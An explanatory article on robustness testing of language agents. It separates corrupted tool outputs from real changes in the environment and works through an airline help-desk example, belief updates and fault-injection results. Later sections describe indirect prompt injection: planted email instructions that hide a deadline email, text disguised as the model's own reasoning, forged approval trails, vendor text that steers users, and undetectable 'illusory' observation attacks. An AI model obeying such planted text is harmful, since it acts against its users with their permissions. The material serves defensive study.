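# Corrupted perception and changed dynamics in robustness tests of language agents

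## How a language agent sees and changes its environment

A language agent is a computer program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks in other software. The model only produces text. Some of that text consists of tool calls, which instruct the surrounding code to run a particular function with particular arguments. An agent can use these calls to search the web, edit files, send email or change entries in a company's database. Its only information about the results is the text that the tools return.

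A language agent's picture of its environment can go wrong in two ways. The text a tool returns can be false, or contain something an attacker planted, while the underlying database is unchanged. Or the text can be accurate, but the environment no longer behaves as the agent expects because a programmer changed a tool or another person edited the same record. Tests of agents often count both as robustness. A score that combines them is hard to interpret because they call for nearly opposite responses.

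### The agent loop

One example is the simulated airline help desk in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). The airline database holds 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and the agent has 13 tools, six of which can change the data. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build agents, still uses a version of this task with 50 scored cases.

Suppose a customer wants to move her return flight from 20 May to 22 May. The work goes round a loop:

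1. The customer's request arrives as text. Code places it in the model's prompt, along with the airline's policy and a description of each tool.
2. The model writes a tool call, here one that looks up the reservation by its number.
3. The code runs that function against the database.
4. The function returns text. This may be the reservation's flights, cabin and passengers, or it may be an error message such as "Error: payment not found".
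5. The code adds the text to the conversation. The model reads the whole conversation again and writes either another call or a message to the customer.

The agent takes several turns to change the database because the airline's policy requires it first to obtain the customer's user id and reservation id, list the details of the change and wait for an explicit yes. The policy also forbids changes to basic economy flights, but the update function does not enforce that rule, so the agent has to. If the lookup wrongly returns "economy" for a basic economy ticket, the agent has no reason to stop and the forbidden change goes through. When the conversation ends, Yao and colleagues compare the final database with the one the correct actions would have produced, and check that the agent gave the customer the facts she needed.

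### The loop as a decision process

The usual mathematical description of such a loop is the partially observable Markov decision process. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, explained it with an office robot whose sensors sometimes misread a corridor as a corner. "Partially observable" means the decision maker cannot see the true situation directly. "Markov" means the next situation depends only on the present one and the action taken. Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, apply the scheme to language agents, and the notation below mostly follows theirs.

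- The environment state, s, is what is actually true in the systems the agent works on. For the airline it is the stored reservations, seats and payment methods. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) adds the customer's own unstated preferences, which are just as hidden from the agent.
- An action, a, is a tool call or a message to the customer.
- The transition function, T, is the rule for how the state changes after an action. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ follows when the agent does a in state s. In the airline simulation T is ordinary Python code with no randomness for database calls: a valid update replaces the old return flight with the new one.
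- An observation, o, is any text or data that reaches the agent, including error messages and tool descriptions.
- The observation function, Z, is the rule that turns the state into what the agent is shown. Z(o | s′, a) is the probability of receiving o after action a has led to state s′. A lookup that works properly has a simple Z: it copies out the stored record.
- The history, h, is the sequence of observations and actions so far, which for a language agent is the conversation in its prompt.

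In each turn of the loop, the model chooses a based on h, the environment moves from s to s′ according to T, the agent receives o according to Z, and the code appends a and o to h. The state s never appears in the model's input.

Since the agent cannot see s, it has to infer it. Kaelbling and colleagues give the ideal way to do so. The agent holds a belief b, a probability for each possible state, and revises it after every observation:

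b′(s′) = Z(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The new confidence in s′ is the chance of seeing this message if s′ were true, times the chance that s′ would have come about, divided by a number that makes the probabilities add up to one. A typical language agent has no code for this calculation and works directly from its history, but the formula shows where an agent can be mistaken. The agent needs a correct idea of Z to know how far to trust a message, and a correct idea of T to know what to expect before the message arrives.

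Agent benchmarks often write these two rules as one. Yao and colleagues define a single function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state and an observation, and *WorldBench* (2026) does the same for office tasks. This describes the software accurately, because one piece of code both edits the record and composes the reply. But a disturbance to "the transition" in such a paper may be a disturbance to either the state change or the observation.

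### Corrupted perception

Corrupted perception changes Z but leaves the state and T intact, so the agent sees something false or planted. He, Dong and colleagues (2026) test this in *SSCBench* on the same airline task. They change the text that the lookup returns so that it shows an earlier return date, while the stored reservation keeps the correct one. Prompt injection is another form of corrupted perception, in which an attacker plants instructions in content the agent will read, such as a web page or a passenger note, hoping that the agent will follow them instead of serving its user.

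If the attacker saved the text of the passenger note in the airline's own database, one field of the state did change. But everything the task is about (the flights, the fare, the customer's wishes) stayed the same, and so did the way the tools work. The planted text does its harm when the agent reads it as an instruction, so it makes sense to treat it as a disturbance of what the agent is shown.

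Corrupted perception can still damage the database. An agent that "corrects" a return date that was never wrong will write its error into the record, and the transition function T will carry out that write faithfully. This still counts as corrupted perception, because the definition depends on where the fault first occurs.

### Changed dynamics

Changed dynamics means that the environment responds differently from what the agent expects. This can happen because the environment's rules changed or because someone else changed its state.

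A change of rules is the easy case, since T itself changes. For example, the airline's programmers might rename a parameter of the update tool, so that a call in the old form fails, or alter a default, so that the same call does something else.

The other form is an outside event, a change of state that the agent did not cause. For example, while the agent is waiting for the customer to confirm, her husband logs in to the airline's website and cancels the return leg. This counts as changed dynamics even though the airline's code is the same, because T gives the probability of the next state after the agent acts, and that state depends on everything that happened in the meantime. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, count "the action of another agent" among such events and include them in the transition probabilities. In their example, a robot moves around an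 office while mail arrives with probability 0.2 at each step, so the transition table for "move" includes the chance that the mailbox fills up. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, likewise make the next state depend on the joint action of everyone present. An agent that assumes the reservation will stay the same between its own calls is relying on an incorrect T, in which the husband does nothing.

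Boutilier and colleagues also describe a model that lists actions and outside events separately and then combines them. In this model, the rule for the agent's own action is unchanged and an extra event has occurred. The classification is the same in both models because the state has changed and the next lookup returns the new state correctly.

Whether the dynamics count as changed therefore depends on what the agent expects. In *τ²-Bench* (2025), a successor to the airline benchmark, the simulated customer also has tools and can, for instance, toggle airplane mode on her phone while the agent is trying to repair the connection. The new setting will surprise only an agent that doesn't allow for the customer's actions.

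Robotics researchers already separate disturbances in much this way. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a set of simulated control tasks with one module that distorts what the robot senses and another that alters the environment. The environment module can change the robot's mechanics, for example by lengthening its torso from 0.3 to 0.5, or disturb its surroundings through wind, friction or human interference. Changed rules and outside events are close software counterparts of these disturbances.

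Six common disturbances, applied to the reservation, sort as follows.

| Disturbance | Environment state | Rule for the agent's calls | Message the agent receives | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instruction | Task facts unchanged | Unchanged | Real content plus a planted order | Corrupted perception |
| False value | Unchanged | Unchanged | Normal-looking result with the wrong return date | Corrupted perception |
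| Renamed parameter | Unchanged | Changed: the old form of the call fails | True error, or a new tool description | Changed dynamics (rules) |
| Changed default | Unchanged until the next call, then not as expected | Changed: same call, different effect | True, but may not mention the default | Changed dynamics (rules) |
| Another user's edit | Changed by someone else | Unchanged | True at the next lookup; earlier results are out of date | Changed dynamics (outside event) |
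| Timeout | Unknown: the update may or may not have gone through | Unknown | Error or no reply | Undecided |

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) classifies the timeout as a transition disturbance. The message alone is not enough to confirm this classification, because a reply can get lost after the update has taken effect.

### Why the difference matters

Suppose the first lookup shows a return date of 20 May and a second shows 18 May. If the second report is false, the agent should distrust it, check the date some other way and leave the record alone. If it believes the report, it may book a hotel for the wrong nights. If the husband really moved the flight, the agent should accept the new date and plan from there, perhaps after asking the customer whether she knows. An agent that mistakes his edit for a glitch may "restore" the old date and undo a decision that was his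 to make.

The mail robot of Boutilier and colleagues has a sensor that reports mail 92% of the time when there is some and 5% of the time when the box is empty. If the box was empty one step ago and the sensor now reports mail, the update formula gives a probability of 0.82 that mail is really there. If the sensor degrades and reports mail half the time from an empty box, that probability falls to 0.32. If the sensor still works but deliveries become more frequent, with a probability of 0.6 per step, it rises to 0.97. The robot should therefore trust the report less after the sensor fault, which changes Z, and more after the change in deliveries, which changes T, but it cannot tell from the report alone which has happened. Language agents face the same difficulty, since the two kinds of disturbance can produce identical text.

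### Robustness tests and fault injection

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards agency NIST's AI risk framework, defines robustness, following an international standard, as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". A robustness test therefore runs a system in normal conditions and again in altered ones, and measures how much its performance drops.

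Waiting for the altered conditions to occur on their own is slow. Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer noted in *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools* that failures in large computer systems are particularly hard to recreate, which is why engineers use fault injection, causing faults on purpose and observing what happens. For language agents, the natural place to inject faults is where tool calls go out and results come back.

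In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) put a small program between the agent and servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The program reads each call, interferes if a preset schedule requires it, and logs what it did. It can swap words in a result, change text into a number, return an error, delay the reply or never reply. The schedule also sets how long a fault lasts. A permanent fault recurs on every later call, a transient one occurs once, and an intermittent one comes and goes.

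Most of the work in designing a robustness test goes into making sure that the fault caused any drop in performance. Iannillo and colleagues ran each of 25 tasks with no fault injector, with an idle injector that changed nothing, and with faults switched on. They repeated this for three random seeds, three agent frameworks and two model sizes, for a total of 1,350 runs. The idle injector made no detectable difference. They could then compare each faulty run with the idle-injector run for the same task and seed, a comparison known as a paired run. With faults on, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10.

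In 55 of the 450 faulty runs behind that 60% drop, no fault fired, in some cases because the agent called no tools. Without those runs, the drop is 67%. More importantly, 91% of the scheduled faults were permanent and 71% were explicit error messages. If a tool never works again, some of the loss is unavoidable however good the agent is. Pooled scores can also hide large differences between faults. In *AgentCheck* (2026), another tool that alters responses on their way to the agent, five agent configurations averaged 8.6 to 10 out of 10 on four tool-execution faults, but only 4.2 to 5.2 on four data-quality faults.

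An injector's position also limits what it can test. If it lets the call run and then alters the reply, it disturbs only Z. If it blocks the call and returns a false error, any update the agent requested never happens, so the environment also fails to respond. The injector cannot produce a change like the husband cancelling the flight. For that, the tester has to edit the database during the run. To change a default, the tester has to edit the tool's code.

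## Why the two can look the same, and what tells them apart

A tester who injects a fault knows whether it is in the tool's reply or in the database. The agent has to infer this from its history, and sometimes no history, however long, is enough to tell the two apart.

### The indistinguishability argument

Let π be the agent's policy, the rule by which it picks its next action from the history so far. The probability of a history h, with actions a₁ to aₙ and observations o₁ to oₙ, splits into two factors:

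Pr(h) = Π(h) × L(h)

Π(h) is the chance that the policy picks those actions, given what it has seen at each step. L(h), the likelihood, is the chance that the environment returns those observations, given the actions:

L(h) = Σ b(s₀) × T(s₁ | s₀, a₁) Z(o₁ | s₁, a₁) × … × T(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, aₙ) Z(oₙ | sₙ, aₙ)

Here b(s₀) is the probability of the starting state, and the sum runs over every sequence of states that could have produced the history. L depends on T and Z only through their products, summed over states the agent never sees, so a change in Z can have exactly the same effect on L as a change in T.

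Suppose two models of the environment, one with an altered Z and one with an altered T, give the same L for every history the policy can produce. By Bayes' rule, the odds between them after seeing h are the prior odds times the ratio of their likelihoods, which is 1. The agent therefore ends with the odds it started with, however many observations it makes. Murjani and Patel (2026) proved this in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* and checked the proof by computer. Their theorem concerns environments whose hidden state follows from the history by fixed rules, but the proof is a single cancellation and works for any two models that assign likelihoods to histories.

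The condition covers only histories that this policy can produce, and a different policy may do better. Murjani and Patel illustrate this with a small maze. The agent sees a cue, left or right, and can then wait or run to the far end. Waiting always returns a new cue, left or right with equal probability. Running returns the original cue in one model and a new random cue in the other. An agent that always waits will never learn which model is true, even though it passes through every hidden state. An agent that sees "left", runs and then sees "right" has ruled out the model in which running returns the original cue.

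### Two reads of one reservation

The smallest airline example is the reservation that shows 20 May at the first lookup and 18 May at the second.

In one model, Edited, the lookup always shows the record accurately, and there is a 5% chance that someone moves the flight to 18 May between the two reads. In the other, Misreported, nobody changes the record, but there is a 5% chance that the lookup shows 18 May from the second read onward. Both models give "20 May, 20 May" with probability 0.95 and "20 May, 18 May" with probability 0.05. If the agent only repeats the lookup, they also give the same probabilities for every later read.

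In practice the two causes will rarely be equally common. Suppose that between the reads there is a 5% chance of a real change and a 2% chance of a corrupted lookup, and that either would show up as 18 May. Once the agent sees the new date, it should put the odds that the change is real at 5 to 2.

Suppose the agent can also check the passenger list for the 18 May flight, using a different tool that reads from a different system. If the flight really moved, the list confirms the new date with probability 0.98 rather than 1, because it may lag a little. If the lookup is corrupted, the list wrongly confirms the new date with probability 0.05.

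| What the agent sees next | Likelihood ratio, changed to corrupted | Odds, changed to corrupted | Probability of a real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | none | 2.5:1 | 71% |
| Passenger list confirms 18 May | 0.98 ÷ 0.05 = 19.6 | 49:1 | 98% |
| Passenger list contradicts 18 May | 0.02 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.021 | about 1:19 | 5% |
| The same lookup shows 18 May again | 1 ÷ 1 = 1 | 2.5:1 | 71% |

A contradiction from the passenger list is counterevidence, an observation that shows a reported fact is false and comes from a source the fault did not affect. After seeing it, the agent goes from thinking a change is likely to thinking it is very unlikely.

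Repeating the lookup adds no information, because a corrupted lookup would repeat its answer just as a correct one would. An agent that counts the repeat as independent confirmation will raise the odds to 49:1, and to about 960:1 after a second repeat. Repeats do help if the fault may go away. For example, if a corrupted lookup has an even chance of recovering before the next read, seeing 18 May again doubles the odds to 5:1.

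The second source's independence also matters. If the passenger list often draws on the same faulty cache, and would confirm the false date half the time, its agreement raises the odds only to 4.9:1.

### Drift and noise in a series of numbers

For a quantity that the agent reads many times, such as a fare, the order of the readings can also carry information. Suppose the true value moves at every step by a random amount wₜ with variance Q, and each reading adds an error vₜ with variance R. Q belongs to the dynamics and R to the observation. The change from one reading to the next is

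dₜ = wₜ + vₜ − vₜ₋₁

and, since the moves and errors are all independent, its variance is Q + 2R. A world with Q = 4 and R = 1 and a world with Q = 1 and R = 2.5 both give a variance of 6. An agent that looks only at how much the readings jump about cannot tell them apart.

The covariance between successive changes differs between the two worlds. A bad reading tends to produce a jump and then a jump back, while a real move persists. The error vₜ₋₁ enters dₜ with a minus sign and dₜ₋₁ with a plus sign, so their covariance is −R, which is −1 in one world and −2.5 in the other.

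The two worlds call for quite different treatment of a new reading. The best estimate moves a fraction K of the way from the prediction to the reading. Let P be the variance of the prediction's error just before the reading arrives. Then:

1. The best weight is K = P ÷ (P + R), so an uncertain prediction raises it and a noisy reading lowers it.
2. After the reading, the remaining variance is (1 − K)P, which equals PR ÷ (P + R).
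3. The next move adds Q. Once things settle down, P must reproduce itself: P = PR ÷ (P + R) + Q.
4. Multiplying out gives P² − QP − QR = 0, so P = (Q + √(Q² + 4QR)) ÷ 2.

In the fast-moving world, Q = 4 and R = 1, so P is 4.83 and the weight K is 0.83. In the noisy world, Q = 1 and R = 2.5, so P is 2.16 and K is 0.46. Swapping the two weights raises the average squared error of the estimate from 0.83 to 1.92 in the fast-moving world and from 1.16 to 1.80 in the noisy one.

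Seeing the difference takes a fair number of readings. The correlations between successive changes are −0.17 and −0.42. With 16 changes, the standard error of each correlation is around 0.2, which is nearly as large as the gap between them.

### When learners mistake noise for change

Neuroscientists call Q volatility and R stochasticity. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, built a simulated learner that has to infer both from the outcomes it sees. Consistent with the formula, it learned faster when the hidden value moved more and slower when the outcomes were noisier.

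They then disabled one half of the learner at a time. Without the part that estimates stochasticity, it attributed all the noise to change, and so learned faster as the outcomes became less reliable. Without the part that estimates volatility, it attributed real change to noise, and so learned more slowly when it needed to keep up. In both cases, this misattribution shifted the response in the wrong direction, which is worse than merely weakening it.

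Piray and Daw also used the model to explain two old animal experiments that seemed to conflict. In one, rats learned that a tone predicted a moderate shock, and then heard a few tones without a shock. These rats adapted faster when the shock later became stronger. In the other, animals that had received a reward on only half the trials from the beginning were slower to adapt when the rewards stopped. In the model, a sudden break after a stable period suggests change, while irregularity from the start suggests noise. The simulations fit results that were already known, so they show that the model can explain the behavior but don't establish that the animals learn this way.

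People vary in how well they make the distinction. In *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, Fang and Piray (2026) had 2,532 people catch bags of coins dropped by a hidden bird. The bird moved about, and wind blew the bags off course. On average, participants relied more on the latest bag when the bird moved more, and less when it was windier. But 349 people relied more on the latest bag when it was windier, though they responded normally to the bird's movement. Another 315 responded normally to the wind but relied less on the latest bag when the bird moved more. Only 526 responded clearly and correctly to both. Fang and Piray defined these groups by numerical cut-offs, and more than half the sample fell into none of them, so the counts don't estimate how common each mistake is.

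Piray and Daw suggested that anxious people in particular mistake noise for change. In Fang and Piray's data, people with the reversed response to wind did score higher on anxiety and depression than those with the reversed response to the bird. *The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes in stochasticity* supports the idea only partly, because the more anxious participants changed their choice after a loss more often when noise rose, but only when volatility was low.

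### Two kinds of robust decision process

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy by trial and error to maximize its reward. The field has separate theories for corrupted perception and changed dynamics.

Robust Markov decision processes deal with an uncertain T. As Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explain, the designer replaces the exact transition probabilities with an uncertainty set. The designer then looks for the policy with the best worst case:

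max over π of min over T in the uncertainty set of the expected reward

The introduction *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives an example of a set of possible transition probabilities, namely all those within a distance ε of the frequencies in past data. The agent sees the true state throughout.

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) define a state-adversarial decision process. An adversary ν shows the agent a false state ν(s), taken from a permitted set B(s), while the environment continues from the true state s. The designer wants the policy that performs best against the most damaging ν.

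Changed dynamics and false observations can require different kinds of policy. For one family of uncertainty sets, Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018) proved in *Robust Markov Decision Process* that some optimal policy is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state. Zhang and colleagues found a three-state counterexample for false observations. The adversary misreports the states so that the normally optimal policy picks the wrong action every time and earns no reward. A policy that acts at random doesn't use the reports, so it still earns some reward. Zhang and colleagues also proved that sometimes no policy based on the current report alone is best in every state. Solving one of these problems therefore doesn't solve the other, although both go by the same name. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) warns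 readers not to confuse them.

Zhang and colleagues also note that a fixed policy and a fixed adversary are together equivalent to a single policy that acts on the true state. Someone reading an agent's logs therefore needs to see the tool replies, as well as the database and the agent's actions, to tell a deceived agent from a bad one.

### Illusory attacks

A careless attacker gives the agent false observations that are impossible under the environment's normal dynamics. If a sensor reports that a cart has jumped a metre in an instant, the agent can conclude that the sensor is wrong. In *Illusory Attacks*, Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) asked how much damage an attacker can do while keeping the false observations consistent with those dynamics.

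One measure of an attack's detectability is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the distribution of histories the victim would see without an attack with the distribution it sees under attack. An attack is ε-illusory if the divergence is at most ε. If the divergence is zero, the attack is perfect, and no statistical test on the history can do better than guessing.

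The smallest example has one step. The environment starts in state A with probability 1/3 and state B with probability 2/3, and the agent must choose the action that suits the state. An attacker who always reports the wrong state cuts the agent's expected reward from 1 to 0, but the agent then sees A two thirds of the time, which reveals the attack over many episodes. The perfect attack reports the wrong state every time the state is A and half the time it is B. The agent then sees A with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, the same as with no attack. Its expected reward is 1/6, so the attacker gives up very little to stay hidden.

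Franzmeyer and colleagues also tried larger simulated control tasks, with a detector tuned to raise a false alarm 3% of the time. It almost always caught earlier kinds of attack but very rarely caught ε-illusory attacks. Ten volunteers who watched videos of two of the tasks had similar trouble spotting the ε-illusory attacks, although ten people are too few to show that nobody could.

To build a perfect attack on these tasks, the researchers draw a false starting state and generate every later observation by running the normal dynamics forward from it. With the same method, corrupted perception can exactly reproduce any change in the dynamics. For example, an attacker who controls everything the airline agent reads could keep a shadow copy of the database, make a fictitious edit to it, apply the agent's calls to it, and answer from it. Whatever the agent does, its history will have exactly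 the same distribution as if someone had really edited the reservation. Z now depends on the whole history, since the attacker has to remember the copy, but the agent can't see that either.

### What breaks the tie

The shadow copy only works if it supplies every observation the agent receives. One channel outside the attacker's control is enough to expose it, provided that the true state affects what that channel reports. Independent sources are therefore the most dependable way to tell corrupted perception from changed dynamics, which is why Franzmeyer and colleagues want better ways to harden observation channels as well as better detectors.

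Probing actions help when the agent's usual behaviour doesn't involve the part of the environment that differs. In *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026), for example, an agent with a memory works through six episodes, and in some runs the researchers alter the database after the third. Each episode opens with only the question and the tool documentation, which are the same whether or not the data changed. The agent can discover the change only if it queries the database instead of answering from memory.

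Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, study the same problem in machines. A motor that the current task hardly uses can weaken without affecting anything the controller observes. They show that passive data then contains no information about the fault, so the controller has to test the motor deliberately to detect it. Similarly, an agent can't observe a changed default in a tool it never calls.

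Some probes work only as a sequence of actions. Murjani and Patel give a case where two different actions in the right order distinguish the models, but neither gives any information alone. A search over whole sequences found the answer, after a search that chose each step for its immediate information gain had found nothing. With two actions to choose from, random exploration finds a required sequence of d steps with probability of about 1 in 2ᵈ, or 1 in 256 for eight steps.

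If the pricing system reads the record for itself, the airline agent could probe by requesting the fare rules for this reservation on the 18 May flight. A read-only probe is preferable because testing the date by trying to change it may create the error the agent was looking for.

Patterns over time are the third source of evidence, and the weakest for an agent on a short task. If a value changes and then changes back without the agent doing anything, that suggests a temporary perception fault, but a real edit that was later reversed would look the same.

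Even without an attacker, two environments can be impossible to tell apart by acting in them and observing the results. In *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability*, Shaw, Manderson and colleagues (2026) constructed two three-state systems with different transition probabilities that produce the same distribution of observations under every sequence of actions. Two of the states look alike whatever the agent does, so the transition probabilities between them can differ without changing what the agent observes. Only the transition function T differs here, but the example shows that experimenting does not always reveal an environment's dynamics.

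Zhang, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs*, give conditions under which an agent *can* recover both T and Z from one long run, up to the names of the states. In the simpler of their two cases:

- Different probabilities over the hidden states must lead to different probabilities over the observations.
- No action may blur the states together so much that the next state loses track of the last one.
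- The policy must try every action with some minimum probability, whatever it has just seen.
- The run must keep returning to every state.

Most of these assumptions fail for an airline help desk. For example, an agent there can't reasonably cancel reservations at random to see what happens. The result also assumes that T and Z stay fixed for the whole run, but the agent needs to learn about a disturbance that has just begun.

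### Where the analogy with text agents fails

Dates and names are not points on a random walk. A false 18 May is no noisier than a false 19 May, and averaging 18 and 20 May gives a date for which no flight was booked. Hejabi, Dehghani and Piray (2026), in *Voltic*, ran a test closer to the agent's situation. Small neural networks read pairs of arbitrary symbols, each a key and its value, and then had to give the current value for each key. Each key appeared three times. In some versions, the true value could change with probability 0.30 before each of the last two appearances. In some versions, the displayed value was wrong with probability 0.25. The hardest version had both.

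The best scores were 99.5% with changes alone, 88.3% with wrong displays alone and 72.9% with both. One version of the network got the best score with changes alone and with both, and another version did with wrong displays alone. If wrong values almost never coincide by chance, a perfect reader would score 100%, 89% and 75% respectively, so most of the loss comes from the evidence rather than the networks. In the combined version, when a key shows the same value twice and then a new one, the new value is right 47% of the time, the old one 37%, and neither 16%. At those rates, the reservation that read 20 May, 20 May, 18 May would be about as unclear.

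A real tool result usually contains more than a bare symbol. It may include a timestamp, a version number or a note such as "changed by account holder at 14:02". These details can immediately show whether the agent's perception was corrupted or the environment changed, if they come from a source the fault did not affect, but they can't if an attacker wrote them. Nobody can estimate with much confidence how probable a particular message is under each cause, so odds as precise as those in the reservation example can't be calculated in practice.

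Language agents are also not the ideal learners that the formulas describe. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) asks agents to explore an environment and describe how it works, both before and after a change. In 36.3% of eligible episodes, the two descriptions were identical. For GPT-6-Luna, the figure was 65.6%. Bayes' rule does not predict what an agent will do, but a tester can use it to work out what the evidence supports and to judge whether the agent looked for the right evidence. For instance, the tester can produce the same text once through a real edit and once through a false report, and judge the agent's search in each case.

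Planted instructions fit the scheme least well. A false date misleads the agent about the reservation, and the agent should weigh it against other evidence. But an agent can obey an injected order to email the customer's details to a stranger even when everything it believes about the reservation is correct.

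## Prompt injection: planted instructions in what the agent reads

Published success rates for prompt injection run from 0% to 100%, partly because testers use different channels and count different things as success.

### From planted text to action

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a typical case. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. One email is a fake marketing message that contains an instruction. The assistant obeys by marking an email about a contract deadline as read and leaving it out of the summary. The summary looks normal, so the user has no reason to check the inbox.

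The attack goes through five steps:

1. The attacker writes to something the agent will later read. This rarely takes any special access. Anyone can send an email, and many people can post a review, comment on code or fill in the note field of an airline booking.
2. The user gives the agent an ordinary task that leads it to that content.
3. The tool returns the content exactly as stored, and the surrounding code adds it to the conversation.
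4. The model reads the planted text together with the user's request and treats it as part of the job.
5. The model writes a tool call that serves the attacker, and the code runs it with the user's permissions.

The attack depends on step 4. A language model receives its whole input as one sequence of text. Labels mark which parts came from the developer, the user and the tools, but the model has only learned to weight those parts differently, and no code forces it to do so. It also can't ignore every instruction in a file, because a coding agent often has to follow the installation steps in a project's documentation. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 often treated planted instructions as legitimate preparation for the task and carried them out alongside the requested work.

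Attackers make the confusion worse by imitating more trusted sources. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attacks in a public competition into 27 strategies, and the most successful was disguising text as the model's own reasoning.

The labels can also be wrong. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines and connect to their email and chat accounts. OpenClaw's code gave tool results their own label, but it labeled messages from anyone in a group chat "user", just like the owner's requests, so the model couldn't use the label to tell a stranger from its owner. All 15 group-chat attacks succeeded with all five models tested, even when the sender had no permission to message the agent privately. These messages also addressed the agent by name, so the comparison with email doesn't isolate the effect of the label.

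### Diverted goals and false beliefs

Planted text can change an agent's next action by changing what the agent believes about the environment or what it is trying to achieve.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, studied a case where only the goal changes. An agent helps a user choose among three options, such as products or travel plans. The provider of one option can write text attached to it, but can't alter the public facts about any option or see the user's private information. In that text, the provider plants instructions for the agent to keep the provider's option in focus, connect it to whatever the agent knows about the user, and offer help with the next steps.

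GPT-5 played the assistant and six language models played the users. Each condition had 144 test cases, and only the provider's text differed between paired runs. Compared with neutral text, the planted text raised the share of cases in which the user explicitly chose the provider's option by an average of 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in the three environments. Real people might be harder or easier to steer than simulated ones. The agent could argue for the option using true facts about it and the user while still working for the provider.

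Other injections include a false claim. Some attacks in LivePI fabricate a trail of approvals for a payment or a change of security settings. Others present the action as already approved, with the agent only needing to resume it. An agent that accepts such a claim may still be working toward its user's goals, but with false information about what the user has authorized.

The two effects call for different defences. The agent can check a claimed approval with the person who supposedly gave it, and a denial would be evidence against it. A bare order to forward the inbox to a stranger contains no claim to check. If an airline agent reads such an order in a passenger note, looking up the reservation again won't help, because the reservation was never in doubt. The agent has to consider whether the note's author had any right to give it instructions.

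Attack success rates usually combine cases where the agent believed a false claim, such as a forged approval, with cases where it just obeyed the planted text. Zhao and colleagues count either as a success if the planted text affected the run and the attacker got what they wanted. A false value without an instruction is a different problem, because the agent makes its mistake while still pursuing the user's goal.

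### How injection benchmarks work

An injection benchmark combines a task for the user, a task for the attacker and an injection point, which is the place in the agent's reading where the attacker's text goes. Three measures follow from this:

- Attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's task.
- Utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack.
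- Utility under attack is the share it completes when the planted text is present.

InjecAgent (Zhan et al., 2024), an early example, put the attacker's text into the reply of a simulated tool, and each case covered a single step. Rashidi (2026) reports in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* that a GPT-4 agent followed the planted instructions in 24% of InjecAgent's 1,054 cases. AgentDojo, also from 2024, gave agents separate tools for email, banking, calendars and shopping in an environment that kept its state between calls. An agent could therefore complete the user's task, the attacker's, both or neither.

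Nguyen and colleagues gave agents a full command line inside an isolated container and tested them on 40 tasks with 56 kinds of attack. They ran 26,220 attacks against 19 models with no defences in place, and the average success rate was 19.6%. They also ran nearly every model on the same tasks without an attack, so the measures can be compared.

Results for two of their models show why both attack success and task completion need to be measured. The attacks succeeded against GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs, yet it completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, about the same as without an attack. At least a fifth of its attacked runs must therefore have ended with both the user's task and the attacker's task done, and a user who checked only the requested work would have found nothing wrong. The attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 8.4% of runs, but it completed the user's task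 in just 52.6% of attacked runs, down from 75.0% without an attack.

A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent never reached the planted text. Rashidi tested this with 20 scenarios and the small model GPT-4o-mini, moving the text one step at a time from the first tool result to the fifth. Attack success fell from 60% to 0%. The table splits the runs by outcome, and the last column counts only runs in which the agent made enough tool calls to reach the text.

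| Position of the planted text | Obeyed | Reached, not obeyed | Never reached | Success, all runs | Success, once reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tool result | 12 | 6 | 2 | 60% | 67% |
| Second | 4 | 3 | 13 | 20% | 57% |
| Third | 2 | 5 | 13 | 10% | 29% |
| Fourth | 0 | 4 | 16 | 0% | 0 of 4 runs |
| Fifth | 0 | 1 | 19 | 0% | 0 of 1 run |

Between the first and second positions, the attack's overall success rate fell by two thirds, but its success rate among agents that reached the planted text barely changed. Most of the apparent safety came from agents finishing before they reached the text. The scenarios needed only three tool calls, so the fourth and fifth positions came after the task would normally have ended. Agents may also have resisted the attack somewhat at the third position, but seven runs are too few to tell.

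Rashidi notes that two thirds of successful attacks came from the first tool result and suggests cleaning only that result as a low-overhead defence. I am wary of this because the figure depends on the test having placed equal numbers of attacks at each position.

An attacker who knew about the defence would simply use a later one.

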